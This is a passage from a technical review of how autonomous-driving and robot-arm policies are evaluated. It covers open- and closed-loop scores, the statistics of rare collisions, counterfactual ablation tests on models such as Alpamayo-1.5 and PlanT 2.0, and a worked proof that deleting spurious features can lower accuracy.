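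The larger change is a second stage, in which the policy plans again from positions the car might have reached four seconds later. Cao and colleagues used each recording to render synthetic camera views from these positions, which lie up to two metres to either side of the expert's path and at various distances along it. The positions nearest to where the policy's first plan ended have the most weight, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in another simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

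The second stage is meant to expose causal confusion as well as poor recovery. It probably does this better for position than for speed, because the researchers kept the car's speed at each new starting point within about 1 metre per second of the expert's. A policy that stays stopped because its own speed is low would therefore rarely be tested at low speed in a scene where the expert was moving.

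### Rates per kilometre and per trial

The most direct measure of safety on the road is the number of collisions or interventions per distance driven. CARLA (2018), an early example, reported the average distance a reinforcement learning policy drove between infractions. In familiar conditions, the policy averaged 0.24 km between collisions with cars and 5.4 km between collisions with pedestrians. In a new town, both distances fell by half or more. Such rates depend on how often the car meets each kind of hazard, so they are comparable only between policies tested on similar roads. Intervention rates also depend on how cautious the safety driver is.

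The usual measure for robot arms is the success rate, the number of successful trials divided by the number attempted. This measures only task performance. Thirty successes in 30 trials, as with the pen-placing arm, does not show whether the arm struck the table on the way. A failed trial may be one where the arm froze harmlessly or one where it crushed the object. Measuring an arm's unsafe-event rate requires counting those events separately, for example unintended contacts, excessive force or emergency stops.

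### Why a policy that hardly moves looks safe

How much credit a policy gets for avoiding collisions by barely moving depends on the measure.

| Measure | Result for a car that never leaves its starting point |
|---|---|
| Displacement error | Low where the expert waited, high where the expert drove |
| Collisions per run | Zero, unless another car hits it |
| Collisions per kilometre | Undefined, as it covers no distance |
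| CARLA driving score | 0 |
| Success rate | 0 |
| PDMS | About 58 in a scene where it starts at rest |

The PDMS figure of 7/12, or 58.3 out of 100, assumes zero for progress and full marks for everything else. It is nearly three times the score for holding speed and heading, and not far below the 65.6 scored by the network that received only ego state.

Dividing the number of unsafe events by distance helps when one car drives half as far as another, but not when a car stops just before every difficult junction, because it then covers only the easy kilometres. Neither a per-run nor a per-kilometre rate alone could have shown that Codevilla and colleagues' 100-hour networks had fewer collisions partly because the cars stood still.

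A study of cue removal has to report the unsafe-event rate and task performance for the same set of scenarios. If collisions and progress both fall by 30%, the policy may have learned nothing about hazards and may only be encountering fewer of them. Comparing it with the original policy driven more slowly would help test this explanation. Lower exposure is an unlikely explanation if collisions fall while progress holds steady or rises.

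### Whether NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving

NAVSIM needs less compute than a full simulator, so many recent papers report mainly its score, PDMS. Wang and colleagues checked how well PDMS predicts closed-loop driving by collecting published results for 15 planners. Among the eight that had both a PDMS and a Bench2Drive driving score, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90 (p = 0.002). The correlation for displacement error was much weaker, at −0.36.

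PDMS put three of the 28 possible pairs of planners in the wrong order. It ranked SafeDrive above Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and DriveSuprim above SparseDriveV2, but the order of each pair was reversed in closed loop. SafeDrive had the best collision term of the eight planners, 99.5, but came fifth on driving score.

Among the separate terms, progress correlated most strongly with the driving score (0.83), followed by staying on the road (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and avoiding at-fault collisions (0.45). Multiplying the road and progress terms, with no collision term, again gave a correlation of 0.90.

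This comparison does not show that avoiding collisions in NAVSIM has little to do with safety. The driving score already includes route completion, so its correlation with progress is partly built in. Wang and colleagues did not compare the collision term with closed-loop collisions. All eight planners also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term, which leaves little variation to correlate with driving score. With so few planners, leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the collision term's correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. Repeat runs of one policy can differ by about five points of driving score, nearly as much as the six-point gap between DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2.

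Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to its caution, which they say triggers CARLA's penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because the driving scores in this comparison come from a version of the test that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Excessive caution could still have kept SafeDrive from completing routes, but its published scores do not show whether it did.

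They also suggest that small deviations build up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses a little progress in NAVSIM. Over a longer drive, it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

### Two sources of the gap between open and closed loop

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasons planners with high open-loop scores drive poorly. They ran planners trained for NAVSIM in closed loop in a different simulator, using scenes from several datasets, and divided the loss in performance into two parts.

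The first is observational shift, which arises because the new simulator's images look different from those in training. If J is the total reward a policy collects, this part is

Δ_obs = J(π, familiar images) − J(π, new images)

with the same planning network in both cases. The researchers trained an extra module to convert the network's internal features from one kind of image to the other, and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

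They call the second part objective mismatch. A planner outputs a path of H steps, but in closed loop the car follows only the first k of them before the planner sees new images and plans again. Open-loop training and scoring treat the whole path as if the car would follow it to the end, with k equal to H, while traffic carries on regardless. The formula is

Δ_obj = J_k\*(π trained for closed loop) − J_H(π trained for open loop)

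where k\* is the best number of steps to follow before replanning. In the *BridgeSim* experiments this gap widened once a simulation ran longer than the planning horizon, and the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell. The researchers consider it the main cause of the poor driving.

The result is consistent with the feedback explanation above, since a policy that copies its own motion would cause most of its harm after the first plan. But Δ_obj compares two policies that were trained differently and follow their plans for different lengths of time, so it does not separate the contribution of shortcuts to the gap from that of ordinary drift or reactive traffic.

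In the runs where traffic reacted to the car, two planners differed by about three points in their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions but by 31 points in route completion. RAP scored 97.7 and completed 77.2% of its routes on average, while DiffusionDriveV2 scored 94.6 and completed 45.9%. The researchers then changed how the planners chose among candidate paths and let them keep an earlier plan unless a new one looked better. RAP improved to 98.3 and 86.2% without retraining.

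### What zero collisions in 24 runs can show

Suppose a policy completes 24 independent test runs without a collision. The highest true collision rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% one-sided confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. A policy that crashes in more than one run out of nine would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 24. For larger tests the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

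| Runs without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 220 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Comparing two policies is harder still. Suppose the original policy collides in 3 of 24 runs and the policy without the suspect cue collides in none of its 24. If removing the cue had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 23% of the time. The original policy would need five collisions, against none, to bring that figure just below the customary 5%. Detecting a fall in the true collision rate from 2% to 1% with 80% probability takes around 2,300 runs of each policy.

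Recorded data have the same problem. In nuScenes tests of its own planners, *MOVER* (2026) counted 29 collisions for one version and 18 for another, out of 15,357 checks each. The second count is more than a third lower, but the p-value for the difference is 0.14. Even that p-value is too low, because the calculation treats collisions as independent when several can come from one scene.

Task performance is usually easier to measure than unsafe events because every run gives a measure of progress and most runs have no collisions. A small study of cue removal can therefore show that a policy became slower but provide almost no evidence about whether it became safer. A finding of "no significant change in collisions" in such a study is not evidence that safety stayed the same.

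### Paired scenarios and repeated training

Running both policies on the same scenarios makes better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose the original policy collides on 30 of 220 routes and the altered policy on 18. Treated as two separate samples, these counts give a p-value of about 0.09. Now suppose that both policies collide on 16 of the same routes, which therefore don't help to compare them. The original policy alone collides on another 14 routes, and the altered policy alone on another 2. If removing the cue had no effect, each of these 16 routes would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.4%.

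The gain from pairing depends on the two policies failing on many of the same routes. If both had failed on only two of the same routes, the split would be 28 to 16 and the p-value would be about 0.1, no better than without pairing. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses paired comparisons in closed loop, with 100 simulated drives per condition on the same routes and random seeds. Fail2Drive, a benchmark described in the next section, pairs the routes themselves.

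Pairing requires care about what counts as a separate observation. Scenes from one drive share the same road, weather and traffic, so *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) resamples whole drives as well as single scenes to estimate uncertainty. In CARLA, runs of the same route can end differently, so *Beyond Infraction Scores* repeats each run with several seeds and treats each result as one random draw.

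Removing a cue usually means training a new network, and even networks trained the same way can score differently. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) warns that intervals based on resampled drives omit this variation. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, three copies of the TransFuser planner that differed only in their random seed had a PDMS of 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. One copy trained without speed and acceleration scored 81.8. Removing these inputs therefore lowered the score by 1.5 to 2.6 points, depending on the copy used for comparison, and a second network trained without them might have changed that range.

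The remedy is to train each version several times, but three runs are barely enough. *MOVER* reports paired differences over three seeds. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side of the average, compared with about two for many seeds.

### Distances for rare collisions on the road

The same reasoning applies to distance. If collisions or interventions occur independently at a constant rate, a policy must drive about 3/r kilometres without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r per kilometre. Showing a rate below one intervention per 100 km therefore takes about 300 km without an intervention, and showing a rate below one serious collision per million kilometres takes about three million kilometres without one.

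Deaths are much rarer. The United States has roughly one road death for every 130 million kilometres driven. Showing that a policy does no worse would take about 390 million kilometres without a death, which is nearly nine years of continuous driving for 100 cars at 50 km/h. If a policy's death rate were one-fifth lower, an 80% chance of showing the improvement would require around 19 billion kilometres. Road tests of research policies, including those of the driving model EponaX discussed later, are far shorter. They can show frequent interventions and clumsy driving, but evidence about rare collisions has to come from simulation or from tests that deliberately put the car in dangerous situations. Rates from such tests apply to the situations chosen, and converting them to a rate per kilometre requires knowing how often those situations occur on real roads.

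## Finding out which cues a policy relies on

A collision count shows that a policy failed, but not which input led to the failure. To find that input, researchers change one input, hold the others fixed, and measure how the policy's action changes. For the dashboard light, they give network A the same view of the road twice, once with the light on and once with it off. If network A brakes only when the light is on, it is using the light.

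### Changing one input at a time

Cercola and colleagues define the influence of something in the scene, such as an obstacle, as the difference it makes to the planned path. In simplified form,

Δ(e) = D(q(o₁, e), q(o₀, e))

Here o₁ and o₀ are observations of the same scene with and without the obstacle, and e is the car's motion history, which stays the same. The function q gives the probability of each path the policy might plan, and D measures the difference between two such distributions. In practice the researchers used simpler measures, such as how far forward the planned path extends. Changing e while holding o fixed shows the influence of the motion history.

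It is often hard to change one cue while keeping everything else fixed. One test in *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) makes a car at a stop line appear parked by repeating the current camera frame and setting the motion history to stationary. The paper points out that this changes both the camera history and the motion history, so the test cannot isolate the effect of motion.

When a cue and a task always occur together in training, the test has to pair them differently, as Xing and colleagues did with viewpoints and instructions. Gerigk and colleagues use tests of this kind to count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. This count distinguishes shortcut use from poor execution, because a robot that picks up the right object and drops it has failed without using the shortcut.

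Whether the action should change depends on what the researchers altered. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible objects in a driving scene by what their removal would do. An active object, such as a green light, affects what the car is doing now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian standing by a crossing, has no effect yet but could have one within half a second. A distractor, such as a van parked well out of the way, could not plausibly affect the car. A sound plan changes when an active object disappears and stays the same when a distractor does. Sorting the objects takes judgement. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the scene descriptions drafted by a language model, and 90% of their edits changed an object's label, most often from a cause to a distractor.

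### Three explanations for a missed hazard

A policy may drive into a stationary car because its network does not represent the car, because the representation has too little influence on the plan, or because the policy cannot produce a path that stops in time. Cercola and colleagues test for each of these causes separately.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the network represent the hazard? | Train a simple classifier to detect the hazard from the network's internal features |
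| Does the hazard influence the action? | Add or remove the hazard, hold the other inputs fixed and compare the planned paths |
| Can the policy produce a safe action? | Supply the correct stopping position while the policy generates its path, and check whether it brakes |

The right repair depends on the answer. For example, a better camera would not help a policy that already represents the hazard but does not act on it.

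A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on a model's internal features. It can find information missing from the model's output. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) gave vision-language models five dashcam frames and asked how fast the car was going. For the three models they examined most closely on this task, the average error was 10.2 to 16.8 km/h for the written answers and 4.7 to 5.8 km/h for the probes.

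A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Winter and colleagues also put a false speed in the prompt and asked six models whether the car was stopped, slow or moving at moderate speed. The median score fell to 11%, below the 33% expected from random guessing, so the models mostly repeated the false speed despite what the images showed. These were general-purpose models answering questions, not policies controlling a car.

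### Alpamayo-1.5 and the stationary obstacle

Alpamayo-1.5 takes in the car's motion history and images from four cameras, then generates a short reasoning text followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Cercola and colleagues tested it without changing its weights. In the CARLA simulator, they built pairs of scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The 144 obstacle scenes covered six sites and six kinds of object, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead. For each scene, they sampled six paths and checked whether the car would enter the area of road covered by the obstacle.

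The car would have entered the obstacle's footprint on 58.1% of the sampled paths, and on 65.0% at six new sites with 91 obstacle scenes. A linear probe separated obstacle scenes from empty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), so the network did represent the obstacles. Yet the car still entered the footprint in every obstacle scene at 8 to 12 metres. On most of the paths at 8 metres, it braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

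The policy could also brake in time. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position during path generation, a repair discussed later, the share of paths entering the footprint fell to 14.5%. All of these paths occurred with the obstacle at 8 metres, where a car or lorry leaves no room to stop. About a quarter of the original 58.1% may therefore have been unavoidable, but the policy could have avoided the rest.

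These tests were open-loop, so the policy could not correct its plan as it approached. The researchers therefore ran it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes and let the policy replan repeatedly. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes that the policy had driven without a front collision, 13 ended in one when the stationary vehicle was added. Gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop when the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away.

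An inserted vehicle might look wrong to the policy. The stricter test from the first section avoided this problem by using a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording and changing only whether it stopped. The test used 24 scenes where only braking would avoid a collision. When the vehicle stopped, the policy slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the vehicle drove on, but still made contact in 13 scenes. It made no contact in the runs where the vehicle kept moving. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence interval for the contact rate when the vehicle stopped runs from 33% to 75%.

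### What Alpamayo-1.5 used instead

The input-removal test described earlier used 120 recorded clips of ordinary driving, and motion history outweighed the cameras about tenfold. Cercola and colleagues repeated the test on 120 clips that NVIDIA had marked as rare events, such as roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and unusual behaviour by other vehicles. On these clips, motion history had about 12 times as much influence as the cameras on the forward part of the path. The cameras had much more relative influence on the sideways part.

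In 273 other recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the length of the planned path had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. This is weak evidence against the policy, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb and the car did not need to brake, so a careful human driver would have produced much the same pattern. The matched scenes are better evidence because only the obstacle differs within each pair, and its presence requires a different path.

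The model's written reasoning had little influence either. Swapping the text between clips moved the forward part of the path less than any other change. In another test, the researchers rotated a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the length of the planned path changed by only 0.41 metres.

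In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly edited the reasoning of four driving models. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed.

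Alpamayo-1.5 generated text describing an upcoming move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them. This may understate the agreement, because a small move left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. Chembu and colleagues report a more extreme result from a single scene, in which substituting contradictory reasoning did not change the model's path. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of which cues it relied on.

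### Limits of the Alpamayo-1.5 results

Every hazard in the study was synthetic, either rendered in CARLA or created by moving or stopping a vehicle in a reconstructed drive. Real recordings contain very few moments when a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed, because human drivers brake or steer away earlier. In the 273 recorded moments, 2.5% of sampled paths entered the object's footprint. The 58.1% figure therefore describes a deliberately dangerous situation and does not estimate crashes per journey.

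The full diagnosis also covers only one model, though Cercola and colleagues ran smaller tests on two others. Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was a hazard, but changing the speed in its prompt changed how often it braked. VaVAM plans from video and has no explicit ego-state input. Its paths entered obstacle footprints much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed loop the two policies collided at the same rate in the same scenes, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of removing the ego state, but VaVAM's results show that a policy without that input can still be unsafe.

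### Moving objects in PlanT 2.0's scenes

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of nearby objects and their exact positions instead of camera images. Gerstenecker and colleagues could therefore move a cone or rotate the car without editing an image, and could rule out a failure to detect the object as an explanation for the policy's behavior.

They first moved a set of roadworks out of the car's lane. The planner made the same evasive manoeuvre when the roadworks stood in the opposite lane, and it also adjusted its path when they stood to the right of the car. It did not react to the warning sign when the cones were gone, so the cones, rather than an obstruction in the lane, appear to have triggered the manoeuvre.

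The rotation test described earlier covered four scenes with oncoming traffic, and the planned speed jumped at about 10 to 15 degrees in all four. The planner's training data contained only successful drives, so it had no examples of a driver who began to pull out and then had to wait. Training already included randomly shifted and rotated starting positions, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

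In a third test, a parked vehicle was about to pull out in front of the car. At longer distances, the planner slowed down before the vehicle moved. CARLA arranges the parked cars in this scenario in a distinctive way, so a policy can recognise the scenario and anticipate the cut-in. When the researchers moved the car to within 6 metres of the vehicle, the planner selected a speed of 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

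This failure depends on feedback. In CARLA, the car's speed determines when the parked vehicle pulls out, so a policy that brakes early delays the event it is braking for. The shortcut therefore brings the car close to a vehicle that has not yet pulled out, a situation that never occurs in the training data, so the policy has no useful example to follow.

Some of the planner's other errors were probably unrelated to shortcuts. When the researchers placed the car very close to an obstacle, the planner still changed lanes at its usual gentle angle and would have hit the obstacle. The expert had nearly always changed lanes the same way, so the data contained no example of a sharper turn.

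Gerstenecker and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to camera-based policies in CARLA, because the causes lie mostly in the training data and the expert. They are less sure about other settings. The perturbation tests also examined only single plans in a few scenes, without executing them.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested such failures in closed loop in *Fail2Drive*, using 100 pairs of CARLA routes that average 219 metres. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving, and the other makes a specific change at the same location with the same traffic. The changes fall into 17 classes, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing part of a roadworks site. The researchers ran seven learned policies three times each.

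| Policy | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

Success rates were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on familiar routes and the largest fall, even though it receives the exact position of every object. A rule-based expert that the researchers had extended for the new situations completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them could be driven.

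How far the performance of the four strongest policies fell depended heavily on the type of change. The next table uses the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low.

| Type of change | Example | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The car needs a new behaviour | Lorries block the whole road | −53.6% |
| The car must steer around something unfamiliar | Roadworks have no warning sign | −33.6% |
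| The car must slow for something unfamiliar | An animal crosses the road | −7.2% |
| The change is irrelevant to driving | Roadworks stand in the opposite lane | −4.4% |

The largest fall in score is the least useful for finding shortcuts. It occurs when lorries or a wall block the whole road and the car has to stop and wait for 60 seconds, which the training data never demonstrated. The matching familiar route has no hazard. The fall therefore reflects both the difficulty of facing a hazard and the lack of any example of how to handle it, and either could lower the score even if the policy relied on no misleading cue.

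Removing part of a familiar hazard is a more direct test, and it showed that policies had learned to depend on different parts of the same roadworks. Removing the cones and leaving only the large construction warning reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0, confirming the earlier open-loop result. Removing the warning sign instead reduced the score of TF++, which uses a camera and lidar, from 33.2 to 0, and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1.

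The small average fall for irrelevant changes also obscures some unnecessary reactions. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre for roadworks outside its lane and for a mailbox on the centre line, and its score in this category fell by 13.7%. Both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower on these routes. A policy can react to an irrelevant cue and still finish without a collision, so success rates alone would not reveal some of this behaviour.

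Results for individual classes are uncertain because the 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or only about six pairs per class. All the tests were run in the CARLA simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the scores carry over to real roads.

### How far driving models use their cameras

Many vision-language-action models for driving receive a text description of the car's speed and recent motion along with the images. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested how much the performance of one such model, Impromptu-VLA, drops when its images are missing or damaged. They used nuScenes for the open-loop test and NeuroNCAP, which simulates imminent collisions and gives safer driving a higher score, for the closed-loop test.

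| Camera input | Displacement error | NeuroNCAP score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Random noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| No image | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution cut by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| Image features shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image raised displacement error by 7.1% and lowered the safety score by 14.6%. He and colleagues conclude that closed-loop safety depends more on vision than open-loop accuracy does. But the two percentages are changes in different quantities, so comparing them directly is weak evidence for that conclusion. The collision rate rose by less than three percentage points. Even with normal images, the model collided in about three-quarters of runs, which suggests that it made limited use of vision to avoid collisions.

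Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made a narrower change to real camera images by removing one pedestrian from each scene. They compared the plans that six policies made with and without that person, and selected cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within a metre of where that person later walked. To create more such cases, they replayed scenes with the car's speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second.

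Making the pedestrian visible both moved the plan and increased the average clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of 787 cases (1.9%). In a separate set of scenes with an input speed of 8 metres per second, Alpamayo-1.5's plans hit the pedestrian 11.2% of the time whether or not the pedestrian was visible. These results from real street scenes agree with the result from synthetic obstacles. But the car was stationary in most of the original recordings, so an input speed of 8 metres per second could contradict what the images showed, especially for models that receive several frames. The test was also open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds.

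Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to resemble night. This changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. A driver may reasonably slow down in the dark, but three of the six policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster.

Their results also show that the direction of a plan's change matters. SimLingo's plans changed more often than those of the other five policies combined, but they moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13. A test that gave credit for any response to pedestrians would have ranked SimLingo first, even though SimLingo came dangerously close to them most often.

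### What ablation cannot show

Ablation can change behaviour simply because the altered input is unfamiliar. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes an earlier warning by Hooker and colleagues that, without retraining, performance may fall either because the input is unfamiliar or because useful information has been lost. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), blanked inputs can make a model misclassify examples that still contain the relevant features, which makes feature-importance scores unreliable.

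In experiments by He and colleagues, cutting the image resolution by 90% lowered the safety score about twice as much as removing the image. The low-resolution image contains more information than no image, so the extra drop probably came from how the model handled an unusual picture. An unfamiliar input can also make a policy look safer. When Cercola and colleagues gave VaVAM the same frame repeatedly instead of a video, its paths stopped entering obstacle footprints, but only because the paths had become too short to reach the obstacles.

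One remedy is to include ablated inputs in training, which *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found made them much less unfamiliar to the model. Another, described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), is to replace the feature with a value that is plausible given all the other inputs, but this works badly for shortcuts. Given a recording of a car slowing down, the plausible value for the brake light is "on", so the replacement would preserve the link that the test needs to break. A test for a shortcut has to use combinations of features that were rare or absent in training.

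Researchers can instead measure the effect of a second edit that is similarly artificial but should not change the policy's behavior. The paraphrases in Manalu and colleagues' study are edits of this kind. Yang and colleagues pasted repainted patches onto empty road, which changed the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. The repainting therefore did not cause most of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

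Ablation can also miss a cue that reaches the policy by two routes. If a network can get the car's speed from both a numerical input and a series of images, blanking either one may change little because the other remains. Winter and colleagues found that probes could classify the car's speed better from five frames than from one, with scores of 74% to 82% compared with 56% to 62%. Blanking the speed input of a policy that receives video therefore leaves some information about speed.

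Even a clean ablation does not distinguish a cause from a shortcut. On a clear road, a car holding 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, and a car holding 20 metres per second covers 128 metres. A sound policy's path should therefore lengthen by 64 metres when its speed input rises from 10 to 20 metres per second. If a stationary car blocks the lane 60 metres ahead, both paths should end before it, which the faster car can achieve by braking firmly at about 3.3 m/s². If the paths still end at 64 and 128 metres, the policy is relying on speed and ignoring the obstacle. Detecting the shortcut requires changing both the speed and the obstacle, and knowing the right action in each case.

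Ablating a cue in a trained policy also cannot show how a policy trained without that cue would behave. VAD planned to stay almost still when its speed input was set to zero, because a speed of zero in training had meant that the car was stationary. A network trained without a speed input would have had to learn to estimate the car's motion in some other way, or to drive without an estimate.

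## Why deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Once researchers know that a policy relies on a shortcut feature, an obvious remedy is to train a new policy without that feature. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that this can increase the error even when the remaining inputs determine the right answer. Their proof uses a form of linear regression simple enough to check by hand.

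The paper compares two models. The core model receives only the core features, which fully determine the target. The full model also receives a spurious feature (the paper's term for a shortcut feature) that is a function of the core features. The data contain no noise, so the spurious feature adds no information, and deleting it leaves the core features intact.

There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the smallest-norm solution. They assume this because earlier work had linked gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, to such solutions.

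### A regression with one training point

Suppose the true output is y = 2a + 2b, and the only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so y = 2. The spurious feature is s = a + 2b, which equals 1 in this example.

Without s, the model has the form pa + qb. In the example b is zero, so any model with p = 2 fits it. The one with the smallest norm has q = 0, which gives 2a. At (a, b) = (0, 1), this model predicts 0, but the true value is 2.

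With s, the model has the form pa + qb + ws and fits the example if p + w = 2. Setting p = w = 1 gives a sum of squares of 2, compared with 4 for the model without s. The prediction is then a + s, or 2a + 2b, which equals the truth everywhere. The training data contained no information about b, but including s happened to give b the right weight.

Now let s = a − 2b. It still equals 1 in the training example, so training again produces a + s. This sum is now 2a − 2b, which predicts −2 at (0, 1).

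| Spurious feature | Error at (0, 1) with s | Error at (0, 1) without s |
|---|---|---|
| s = a + 2b | 0 | 2 |
| s = a − 2b | 4 | 2 |

The training example has the same values of a, b, s and y in both cases, so it cannot show whether deleting s will help.

### The general condition

Let z be the list of core features, with y = θ·z and s = β·z. A direction is "seen" if the training inputs vary along it, and P is the projection onto the seen directions. In the example, a is seen and b is unseen.

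1. The core model's weights are Pθ. Any weight in an unseen direction would increase the norm without improving the fit.
2. If the full model gives s a weight of w, its other weights have to fit what remains, y − ws = (θ − wβ)·z. The smallest weights that do so are P(θ − wβ).
3. Training chooses the w that minimises ‖Pθ − wPβ‖² + w². Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (Pθ·Pβ) / (1 + ‖Pβ‖²).
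4. Both models are exact in the seen directions. For a new input, let t be the part of the target that comes from unseen directions, and r the part of s that does. The core model is wrong by t, and the full model by t − wr.
5. Keeping s gives a lower mean squared error if E[(t − wr)²] < E[t²], which simplifies to w²E[r²] < 2wE[tr].

Keeping s therefore helps exactly when w lies strictly between 0 and 2E[tr]/E[r²]. The seen directions alone determine w, but whether it helps depends on how the target and the spurious feature are related in the unseen directions. If s = a + kb in the example, w is 1 and the second bound at (0, 1) is 4/k, so keeping s helps for any k between 0 and 4.

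The averages in the condition are over the test inputs, so one deletion can help some groups and harm others. Khani and Liang illustrate this with y = 2a + 2b + 2c, s = a + 2b − 2c and a single training point at (1, 0, 0). The full model predicts 2a + 2b − 2c and the core model 2a. Deleting s increases the error on inputs that vary mainly in b and reduces it on inputs that vary mainly in c. (One sentence in their discussion of this example swaps the two groups.)

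### Why balanced data are not enough

A common precaution is to balance the training data so that the spurious feature and the target are statistically independent. Khani and Liang show that this does not guarantee any particular effect from deleting the feature. In one of their examples, the target is y = a + c and the spurious feature is s = a + b − c − d. The training points, written as (a, b, c, d), are (1, 0, 0, 0), where y = 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), where y = 0. Since s is 1 at both points, it carries no information about y. The full model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because that reduces the norm of the weights.

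Two test sets can have these same values of s and y, yet the core model can have the lower error on one and the full model on the other. At (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), the full model's mean squared error is 0.94 and the core model's is 0.5. At (0, 0, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1, −2), the full model's is 0.44 and the core model's is 1. So equalising how often drivers brake at each speed would not be enough to show whether a policy should receive the vehicle's speed as an input.

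Deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the target and the spurious feature depend on entirely different core features. In that case, deletion does not lower accuracy if the test inputs also vary equally and independently in every direction, but real images and driving scenes do not vary this way. When the spurious feature is instead always a fixed multiple of the target, keeping it never increases the error.

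### The self-training remedy

Khani and Liang propose a version of robust self-training that deletes the spurious feature while keeping the full model's predictions. The full model, which uses the feature, first labels a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model then trains without the feature on both the original labels and the generated ones. They prove that the new model's predictions match the full model's exactly in the linear setting, given enough varied unlabelled examples.

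In the first version of the example, the full model labels the point (0, 1) as 2. A model without s that fits both points learns 2a + 2b, which is correct. But if s = a − 2b, the full model labels that point as −2, and the model without s learns 2a − 2b. Self-training therefore passes on the full model's mistakes as well as its accuracy.

This is a serious limitation for copying policies. If the labels come from a policy that relies on its past motion, a new policy without that input could still learn to infer the motion from a series of images and copy it.

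### Results on photographs and comments

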